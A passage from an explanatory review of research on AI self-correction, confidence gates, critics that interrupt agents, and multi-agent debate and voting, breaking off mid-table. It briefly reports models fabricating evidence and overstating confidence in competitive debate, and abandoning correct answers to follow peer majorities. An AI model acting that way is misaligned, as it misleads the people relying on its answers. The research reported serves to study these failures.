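With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the gate allowed 276 revisions that corrected wrong answers and 106 that made correct answers wrong. Accuracy was still 5.2 points higher than with the first answers and 13.7 points higher than with revising everything. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the gate left accuracy unchanged and missed a gain of 27.6 points.

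The Qwen2.5-7B result is also far from typical. Gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 settings on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median gain over never revising was 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause.

Choosing one policy for a whole setting is easier. For each model and task, Zhang's selector chose between never revising, always revising and using the gate, and it correctly chose to revise everything for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause. However, its choices were less accurate than the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings. On BoolQ, the chosen policies used a median of 56.5 percent fewer tokens than revising everything would have, so the gates may be worth using there for the savings alone. On Corr2Cause, the median saving was 2 percent.

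Some of the gates may have detected badly formatted answers more than doubtful ones. Simple rules based only on the format of the response had a median gain of 0.4 points on BoolQ, nearly as much as the full gates, though Zhang did not test them on exactly the same models. Several scores also suggest formatting trouble. Devstral 2 fell from 91.4 to 30.5 percent when it revised its BoolQ answers. Guessing would score well above that on yes-or-no questions, so the software probably could not read many of the revisions. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 40.9 percent of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B solved 81.8 percent of a sample of them in one test in *The Calibration Floor*. If answers are missing or cut off, a higher token limit or a stricter output format would be a better remedy than a gate.

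Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. The surviving records do not link every result to the gate settings that produced it, so Zhang cannot confirm that the test questions were always separate from the tuning questions. Zhang could check individual answers for only two GSM8K settings, and that check covered the first and revised answers, not the gates. In three other settings, the gate revised every answer according to the records, yet its accuracy differs from that of always revising, when the two should be identical. The reported gains from gating could therefore be too high. Zhang also did not test the leading commercial models.

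*The Calibration Floor* tested confidence gates under stricter conditions, keeping the answers to the test questions encrypted until the threshold was fixed. It did not count revisions that only repaired formatting. Among 25 combinations of model and task, it found one where a gate might help. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed enough answers for a gate to matter, but their confidence was too unreliable to guide it. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had more useful confidence signals but seldom changed their answers, so a perfect gate could have added at most 3.6 points. In the one promising case, Qwen3.5-9B on trivia questions, the gate fixed in advance gained half a point, which was not a significant improvement over revising the same number of answers at random.

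Asking the model itself to decide which answers to revise was no more reliable. An earlier study told GPT-3.5 to keep its answer if it was confident and update it otherwise, with a further round to settle any disagreement. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9 to 78.5 percent. When *The Calibration Floor* repeated the procedure word for word, accuracy fell from 81.8 to 81.5 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and from 89.5 to 88.2 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

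### Does a gate have to know the right answer?

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) offers a reason why gates are so hard to build. Suppose a model answers a question, learns that other agents disagree and changes its answer. The change does harm exactly when the first answer was right. A gate that blocks harmful changes must therefore recognize when the first answer was right, and a system that could do that reliably would hardly need the other agents' opinions. Hu concludes that no gate can perform better than the system's existing information about its own correctness allows.

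In one of Hu's runs, Qwen2.5-7B was asked why an ice cube melts in someone's hand, and it correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. It then received answers from three peers, which had all chosen the reverse, and switched to theirs. To block the switch, a filter would have needed to determine which way the heat moves, which was the original question.

The logic is sound, but it leaves open how well a system can predict whether its own answers are correct. Hu measured this mainly with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The models saw how many peers had chosen another option but did not see any arguments. The best available signals had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89. Larger models did not do much better. At 72 billion parameters, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.67 on the two sets of questions. On competition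 mathematics, where two models wrote out their answers, they were only 0.58 and 0.62.

Hu then tried several ways to filter the changes. A confidence gate blocked about 95 percent of the harmful changes but also most of the beneficial ones. A classifier based on the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance. A probe of the model's internal activity scored 0.81 to 0.83, within the range Hu had found for self-knowledge.

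Hu also pushed the models' internal activity along a direction associated with correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, moderate pushes barely affected harmful or beneficial changes. In Qwen2.5-3B, the strongest push reduced the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 96 to about 33 percent, and the share of wrong answers that it changed from 98 to about 68 percent. Hu doesn't consider this a usable way to prevent harmful changes because it also suppressed many beneficial ones. But it suppressed harmful changes much more, so the claim that the two always move together is too strong for that model.

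An imperfect filter can still be useful. Zhang's gate for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ allowed more than a hundred harmful changes and still raised accuracy. Hu acknowledges that whether a threshold improves accuracy depends on the ratio of harmful to beneficial changes. When harmful changes are much more common, the best policy may be to block every change. In one set of 452 changes by Qwen2.5-7B, 333 abandoned a right answer and 119 abandoned a wrong one. Ignoring the peers would have left at least 214 more answers right. The true difference is probably larger, because Hu's definition counts any change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong.

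Hu's argument is therefore best read as a limit on how selective a gate can be without new evidence. The limit does not apply to a system that runs a test or looks up a document before revising, which Hu recommends. Asking the model to think harder is a weaker substitute. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor reflection before revising reliably reduced harmful changes while keeping the beneficial ones.

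### Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task

When an agent works through a long task, a gate has more information to use because it can watch the agent's actions, and it can step in when the run seems to be going wrong. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* with a critic, a small model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs to predict whether the agent would fail. On tasks the critic had not seen, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94, better than any signal in Hu's experiments.

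When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60 percent, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The software could interrupt up to three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tried each method with and without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without the critic and in the best of the four versions. GAIA contains varied research tasks, and the other two sets of tasks are the Wikipedia questions and simulated household from the tests of Reflexion.

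| Task | Agent's model | No critic | Best version with critic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

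The critic never helped on HotPotQA or GAIA, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by at least 25 points on each. It helped a little in the simulated household, where the agents nearly always failed anyway and so had few successes to lose.

All of the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from tasks that the agent would have finished correctly within its first two steps. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo", if it wasn't interrupted. After three interruptions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. In another task, it could immediately name the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*, but an interruption led it to search, the search triggered another interruption, and it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from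 3.3 to 46.1 percent.

### Why accurate predictions were not enough

The critic scored high on recorded runs but raised many false alarms in use. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly when left alone, yet the software interrupted it three times on 78 of them. Since it got only 42 wrong on its own, at least 36 of the interrupted questions were ones it would have answered correctly.

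The timing of the interruptions was also barely better than random. Qwen-3-8B completed 51 percent of the HotPotQA tasks with the critic and 49 percent when the software interrupted equally often at random moments. A rule that allowed no interruptions until after the fifth step scored 53 percent. Raising the critic's threshold to 70 percent brought the score to 54 percent, below the 57 percent that the agent scored alone.

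Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the software could predict perfectly which runs would fail and interrupted only those, success on HotPotQA would rise by just 4 to 8 points, because most of those runs would still fail. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points. Both figures assume perfect judgment, so neither is achievable in practice, but the comparison suggests that a second attempt has more potential than an interruption.

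Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks before turning on a critic, to measure how often interruptions rescue failing runs and how often they ruin successful ones. In their household trial, interruptions rescued 12 percent of the failures and ruined 56 percent of the successes. By the break-even condition, interruption at those rates helps only if the agent fails more than 82 percent of the time. The agent was failing 89 percent of the time, which correctly predicted a small gain. But an agent that succeeds on a tenth of its tasks produces only about five successes in each 50-task trial, which is very few for estimating how often interruptions ruin them.

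Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. Its pooled counts for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA and GAIA are 61 rescued runs and 62 ruined ones, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged, but the paper reports a 25-point drop. The measured success rates are better evidence because the large losses appeared in every repetition.

Another reason to hold back is that agents often fix their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the error on the next step and soon reopened the airline's site. A monitor that reported this error would have been correct, but interrupting the agent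 might have achieved nothing. Agents recovered from 55 percent of errors in the mainly desktop tasks and 33 percent in the web tasks, though the two sets of agents also ran on different models.

Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict which errors an agent would fix by itself. It scored 73 to 74 percent on macro-F1, an average over the two outcomes, so it was useful but often wrong. They did not test whether interrupting the agent only for the other errors would raise success rates, and a warning may not help the agent fix an error it can't fix alone.

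### Predicting the effect of stepping in

A gate could instead learn to predict whether intervening will change the outcome. Human judgment makes poor training examples for this. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same guidelines to mark where someone should have intervened in agents' runs. They agreed on when to intervene only slightly more often than chance, and did not agree at all on the kind of intervention.

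Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, avoided human labeling by running each task with and without an extra look. They used Qwen3-14B in the simulated household and sometimes made the agent's observations out of date or left information out. They then split the run into two copies from the same point. In one copy the agent continued, and in the other the software made it look around again. Comparing the outcomes shows whether the extra look rescued the task, ruined it or made no difference.

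Even this mild intervention did harm when the agent's information was accurate. On 93 tasks that the agent could complete, an immediate second look turned six successes into failures. When the information was out of date, a second look did more good than harm on average. In one comparison, it turned ten failures into successes, but eight of those tasks also succeeded when the software performed the look and hid the result from the agent, so the benefit did not come only from better information.

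Xiao and colleagues used the paired runs to train a gate that estimates the chance of success if the software leaves the agent alone, a, and the chance if it steps in, b. It scores each possible intervention as

(1 − a)b − 2a(1 − b)

The first part is large when the agent is likely to fail alone and succeed with help. The second part is large when the agent is likely to succeed alone and fail with help, and it counts double because ruining a good run is the most important outcome to avoid. If the chance of success is 0.7 alone (a) and 0.8 with help (b), the score is 0.24 − 0.28 = −0.04, so the gate doesn't step in even though doing so would slightly improve the agent's chances. The gate also requires strong signs that the agent has received faulty information, and it steps in at most once per task.

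With the gate, the success rate on 300 new runs rose from 70.3 to 73.3 percent. The gate turned 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures, and it never interrupted an agent that had accurate information. These results are better than the critic's on HotPotQA and GAIA, but the conditions were favourable because three-quarters of the runs contained a planted error.

Predicting the effect of stepping in also worked little better than detecting that something was wrong. A gate that checked only for faulty information, and stepped in about as often, reached 72.3 percent, with six rescues and no ruined runs. The two gates differed by three runs in 300, which could easily be chance.

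## Do agents that review each other catch different errors?

A gate is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones because it usually has only the model's own information. A second agent could add new information if it catches errors that the first one misses.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of the faults in a program. If three reviewers miss faults independently, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If the three are identical, they all miss the same 20 percent, and the second and third reviews add work without catching any more faults.

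Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Suppose no reviewer can see 10 percent of the faults, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20 percent overall, but the share that all three miss is

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1 percent

A hundred such reviewers would still miss 10 percent, so adding one that misses different errors would help more than adding others that miss the same ones.

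Independent reviewers also raise more false alarms between them. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 10 percent of correct answers, 27 percent of correct answers will get at least one objection. An agent that gives in to every objection will then change a lot of correct work, so peer review also depends on whether agents can tell good objections from bad ones.

### How often models make the same mistakes

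*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Some of this agreement is probably because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Whatever the cause, a reviewer is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself.

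Choosing a reviewer from another company helps less than one might expect. Models from the same company shared more errors, but after adjusting for accuracy, the average difference was about two percentage points on the first collection and seven on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

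Shared errors also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Models are still particularly bad at judging their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers of answers to questions about medical images. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

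Copies of a model also make similar choices in open-ended work. When Anthropic had 30 agents running the same model start building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

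These results favour using a different model as reviewer, but the reviewer must also be good enough to find the errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost every step as correct, whichever model had written it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. GPT-5 therefore caught a larger share of its own errors than of Gemini's, which suggests that some errors are hard to catch whichever model reviews them.

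*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers while keeping the number of reviews the same. The test used 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors, all generated by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the logs. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7 percent.

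That is a large gain for the same number of calls, but it may not come from the difference between the models. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session. Song also lacks the raw output of Claude's reviews and excluded one set of reviews whose origin was uncertain.

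### Weaker agents can pull down stronger ones

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied debate in groups of three agents built from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. It compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. The questions came from CommonSenseQA, GSM8K and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, in percent, for six of the ten groups.

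| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

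Debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups on CommonSenseQA and for seven on MMLU, but raised it for six on GSM8K. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of roughly one to four points.

The effect of the weaker agent is clearest in the last two rows. Three Llama agents lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points by debating. When Mistral replaced one of them, the group lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points, about twice as much, even though the stronger agents were in the majority.

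Stronger agents can also help weaker ones, as in the group with one GPT-4o mini and two Llama agents. But GPT-4o mini alone scored higher than the group did after debate, with 82.6 percent versus 68.0 on MMLU and 93.2 versus 92.8 on GSM8K.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, which suggests that they were influenced partly by how many agents held each answer. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. This did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases it increased them. The agents may already have been trying to be correct and have treated disagreement as evidence that they were wrong.

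### Ten copies of the same model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured what the exchange of reasoning adds when every agent runs on the same model. Ten agents answered a question, revised their answers in a second and third round, and then voted. The experiment had three versions:

- In the debate, each agent read the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
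- In isolated self-correction, each agent had the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer.
- In the control, each agent read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems.

The control tests whether extra text in the prompt has an effect by itself. The problems came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school math problems with larger, more unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult questions on subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. Accuracy is in percent, and token counts are averages per problem for the whole team.

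| Problems and model | Debate | Isolated self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
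| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored below isolated self-correction in every row while using more than twice as many tokens, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. In five of the six rows, the agents did better after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after reading their peers' solutions to the problem they were solving. Some of the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic steps, but it could not have given the agents the answer.

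The self-correction figures come from a vote of ten agents, so they don't show that a single agent should reread its work. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave one agent ten times the usual output limit and told it to verify its work. It did about as well as the ten-agent debate, or better, using a fraction of the tokens.

The debating agents mostly followed the majority. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 73 percent of the time, and still did so 69 percent of the time when each agent saw only two peers instead of nine. Following the majority was not always harmful, since the debating Qwen agents corrected 18.8 percent of wrong answers per round and made only 6.9 percent of right ones wrong. But the group did better when its members never saw each other's answers.

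Ministral lost the most. Its debating agents abandoned right answers 70 percent of the time on GSM-Hard. In 100 cases, isolated self-correction reached the right answer and debate did not. At least one agent had started with the right answer in 96 of those cases, and a majority had in 56, so a vote before the debate would have solved those 56.

Part of that loss may have occurred because each agent could write only 350 tokens per turn on GSM-Hard. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tried the same limit on MMLU-Hard, it cut off Ministral's long replies to its peers, and the software could not read 82 percent of the answers. They raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for MMLU-Hard but kept the lower one for GSM-Hard. Debate was only 3.3 points behind on MMLU-Hard with the higher limit.

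All three models are small. Conformity was even higher, at 95 percent, in a preliminary test with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test reasoning models or the leading commercial ones.

### Why voting provides most of the gain

Debate often does better than a single agent, but it combines discussion with a vote, and a simple mathematical model suggests that most of the improvement comes from the vote.

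In the model by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its tally. When it reads the group's answers, it adds one to the matching tally for each. Suppose an agent's tallies total A, a share p of which belongs to the right answer. It then reads N answers, each with the same probability p of being right. The expected share for the right answer becomes

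(pA + Np)/(A + N) = p

For example, say an agent starts with six points out of ten for the right answer. It then reads five answers, of which three are right on average. Its tally rises to nine out of fifteen, which is still 60 percent. The share may go up or down in any one debate, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Voting can raise accuracy without discussion. If five agents independently choose between two answers and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. Discussion can undo this gain by making the agents' answers more alike. If the five always talk until they agree, and each is still right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time.

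The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the group's average belief in the right answer equals the agent's own, which holds for identical agents that all see one another's answers but not for a weak agent reading a strong agent's answers. The second, more important assumption is that every answer counts the same, however good the argument for it. The result therefore applies to agents that respond only to how many others gave each answer, and it leaves open what happens when agents can recognize a better argument.

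Choi and colleagues compared a vote of five agents with a debate among the same five on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent, the vote 76.9 percent, and two rounds of debate 73.8 percent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.3 percent. The vote scored higher with both models, though it used five responses per question and the debate used fifteen. Huang and colleagues had also found that voting beat debate on GSM8K when both used nine responses.

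Qwen's average depends heavily on one test, a set of arithmetic problems on which voting scored 99 percent and debate 76 percent. On the other six tests, debate was slightly ahead, at 73.4 percent to 73.2. Llama still did better with voting on those six, at 69.7 percent to 67.2. These results suggest that debate was at best slightly more accurate than voting, and sometimes much less accurate.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate keep more right answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. For Qwen, this raised the average after two rounds from 73.3 to about 76.3 percent, slightly below the plain vote. In another version, debate did much better than voting, but, as in the earlier tests, the software used the answer key to lock in right answers, which no real user could do.

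Assigning roles is an easy way to make copies of a model differ. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents prompts describing them as specialists such as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On professional medicine questions, two rounds of debate scored 84.2 percent and the vote scored 82.4 percent. On grade-school mathematics, where the roles included a lawyer and an economist, the debate scored 80.3 percent and the vote scored 93.7 percent. A role changes what the model writes about, but the agents still share the same training and much of the same knowledge.

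### When each agent has different facts

In all of these debates, every agent received the same question and information. Discussion should be more valuable when each agent knows something the others don't.

Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and the right choice became clear only when the group combined them. Voting without discussion would fail because each agent's information, taken alone, favoured the wrong option.

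After discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups running on the other Claude models, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. Anthropic compares the failures to those of human groups, where people don't mention what only they know or don't press the point once the others seem to agree.

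A single agent performs better and costs less than a group when the developer can put all the facts in one prompt. Groups make more sense when the material is too long for one agent to read or when different agents must work in different places.

Telling agents to trust their peers more would not be a safe remedy. An agent that believed every colleague would do well in the first test but badly in another that Anthropic ran, where the agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent was not warned that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

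*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) tested much larger groups. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag. Some pieces identify the country, while others fit several. The agents exchange messages in pairs and try to work out which of 28 flags it is. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose as the group grew from 4 agents to 16, then fell as it grew towards 128.

Small and large groups failed in different ways. With four agents, about 30 percent of runs ended in agreement on the wrong country. With 128 agents this never happened, but nearly 60 percent of runs ended in a split between two or more countries. In one example, a group of 16 agents shown the French flag agreed on France, while a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical stripes.

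A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 20 percent of the pieces clearly identify the right country, 5 percent seem to identify a rival, and the rest are ambiguous.

| Agents | Chance that no agent has clear evidence for the truth | Chance that at least one agent has evidence for the rival |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 41% | 19% |
| 16 | 3% | 56% |
| 64 | less than 0.1% | 96% |

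Small groups often lack the evidence they need. Large groups nearly always have it, but they also nearly always include agents with an apparently good reason to believe something else, who keep repeating their view to the undecided agents. Pavlova and Tanaka found that this doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy, since in the simplest version of their mathematical model average accuracy never falls as the group grows. When they used the mix of evidence measured in each run, the model's accuracy did peak, but at 32 agents instead of 16.

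Sixteen agents is not a recommended team size, since each point on the curve comes from about 40 runs. Shaw also notes in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a summary from the laboratory that ran the study, that the number is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. Beyond that peak, larger groups used more tokens and performed worse.

When eight agents could all see one another's current answers, stronger instructions to rely on peers raised the average share of agents with the right answer from 54 to 81 percent. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the debates, probably because each agent's peers had seen parts of the flag that it had not. When 16 agents talked only in pairs, a fairly strong instruction worked best. The strongest one did worse because it made agents too dependent on whoever spoke to them.

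In the version with shared answers, the best groups of eight mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally accurate when guessing alone from a piece of the flag, but they made different errors. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named countries that didn't fit its piece. GPT-5.4 was better at using its peers' messages to find a country that also fitted its own piece. Tanaka told Engelland, "Voting only works if the population is diverse" (*What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, 2026).

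The choice of model also mattered when a manager made the final decision from the reports, without seeing any part of the flag. Accuracy was 57 percent with GPT-5.4 as the manager and about 48 percent with GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed a poor choice for any role that required independence, because in a separate test it switched away from the correct country as contrary messages accumulated, even when its own piece of the flag ruled out every alternative.

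### Making evidence count for more than numbers

The strongest defence of debate is that most researchers have tested badly designed versions of it. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, first calculated how much a perfect exchange could help. They had different models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. If a pair of models always settled on the right verdict whenever either had it, they would make 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than the better of the two alone. That is an upper limit, but it shows that the models often made different errors.

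Chen and colleagues argue that the usual designs waste this potential by giving agents the wrong goal. In a competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned side and tries to convince a judge. It can win with a false claim as easily as with a true one, and in the experiments agents invented evidence and overstated their confidence. In a debate that aims for consensus, agents can succeed by agreeing, so they repeat each other and drop objections that might have changed the result.

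In their alternative, the agents' task is to help the judge find the truth. Each agent must support its claims with quotations, and the software checks that the quotations appear in the source. The agents also look for weaknesses in their own arguments, concede good points and add evidence the other agent missed. If their first answers agree, the software skips the debate, which saves computation but leaves any shared errors uncorrected.

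Chen and colleagues measured performance with the F2 score, which combines the share of mistakes a checker finds with the share of its reports that are correct, weighting the first more heavily. The table shows average scores out of 100 over ten repetitions. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
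| GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The collaborative debate scored highest of the three designs for every pair, so the instructions matter. It beat the better model alone by only 2.6 and 2.1 points for the two well-matched pairs, which are the same two models with the judge's role reversed. Adding Mistral Small, a much weaker checker, helped Llama but made GPT-4o mini do worse than it did alone.

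The F2 score also favors checkers that report many mistakes. If 60 percent of the answers contained a mistake, a checker that flagged every answer would score 88. In a single run with GPT-4o mini and Llama, the collaborative debate scored 4.1 points higher than GPT-4o mini alone on F2, but only 1.4 points higher on F1, which gives equal weight to finding mistakes and avoiding false alarms.

Chen and colleagues do account for the extra computing that debate uses. At about 14,700 tokens per item, the collaborative debate scored higher than a vote over 14 answers from either GPT-4o mini or Llama alone. A vote that drew on both models levelled off at about 82 on F2 and still trailed the debate after 28 calls. This is better evidence for discussion than a comparison with one unaided answer, because neither extra samples nor a simple mixture of models produced the same gain.

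The advantage was less consistent on mathematics. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B alone solved 13.3 percent of the problems whether it had 4, 8 or 16 calls per problem. When it debated with Llama-3.1-8B, the pair solved 10 percent with 4 or 8 calls and 20 percent with 16. The competition has only 30 problems, so these differences are one or two problems. On GSM8K, where Qwen already solved about nine problems in ten, the collaborative debate did no better than Qwen alone at any of these call counts.

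## Does longer checking keep helping?

In most of the experiments so far, a model answered and then checked its answer because the software prompted it to. Reasoning models also check while they work. Developers train them, largely by rewarding right answers, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This training makes sentences such as "Wait, let me check that" much more common. An agent built on such a model may check its work many times even if nobody tells it to.

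Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 15 while calculating an invoice total. Rechecking might help it correct a wrong answer, such as 170, to 180. If the answer was already 180, rechecking confirms it but mostly just uses extra tokens. Occasionally a model keeps writing "12 × 15 = 180, let me verify" until it reaches its length limit, and it never gives the total.

### How often a recheck changes anything

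Long, Jiang and colleagues (*Self-Verification Dilemma*, 2026) collected the reasoning of four open models on competition mathematics, split it into steps and had GPT-5 label each step. Often a third or more of the steps were reflective, meaning the model questioned or assessed its own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 percent of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, while others reconsidered the approach. Only about 5 to 15 percent of the rechecks found an error.

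Reflective steps made up a larger share of the reasoning on MATH500 than on the harder AIME problems, so the models did not concentrate their checking on the problems they were most likely to get wrong.

The 5 to 15 percent figure depends on the sample. In a separate collection of about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, GPT-5 labeled roughly 30 percent as necessary. Checking can be worthwhile even when the rate is low, because a single uncorrected error can make the final answer wrong. If one recheck in ten corrects something, a solution with ten rechecks contains one correction on average.

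To see how much the rechecks contributed, Long and colleagues suppressed them. When a small classifier detected a sentence that began a recheck, the software inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking and that the model would move on. A selective version first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection and inserted the statement only if more than 80 percent of them had been unnecessary. The table shows their reported averages for five sets of mathematics problems, with accuracy in percent.

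| Model | Accuracy, all rechecks allowed | Accuracy, all suppressed | Accuracy, some suppressed | Change in length, all suppressed | Change in length, some suppressed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
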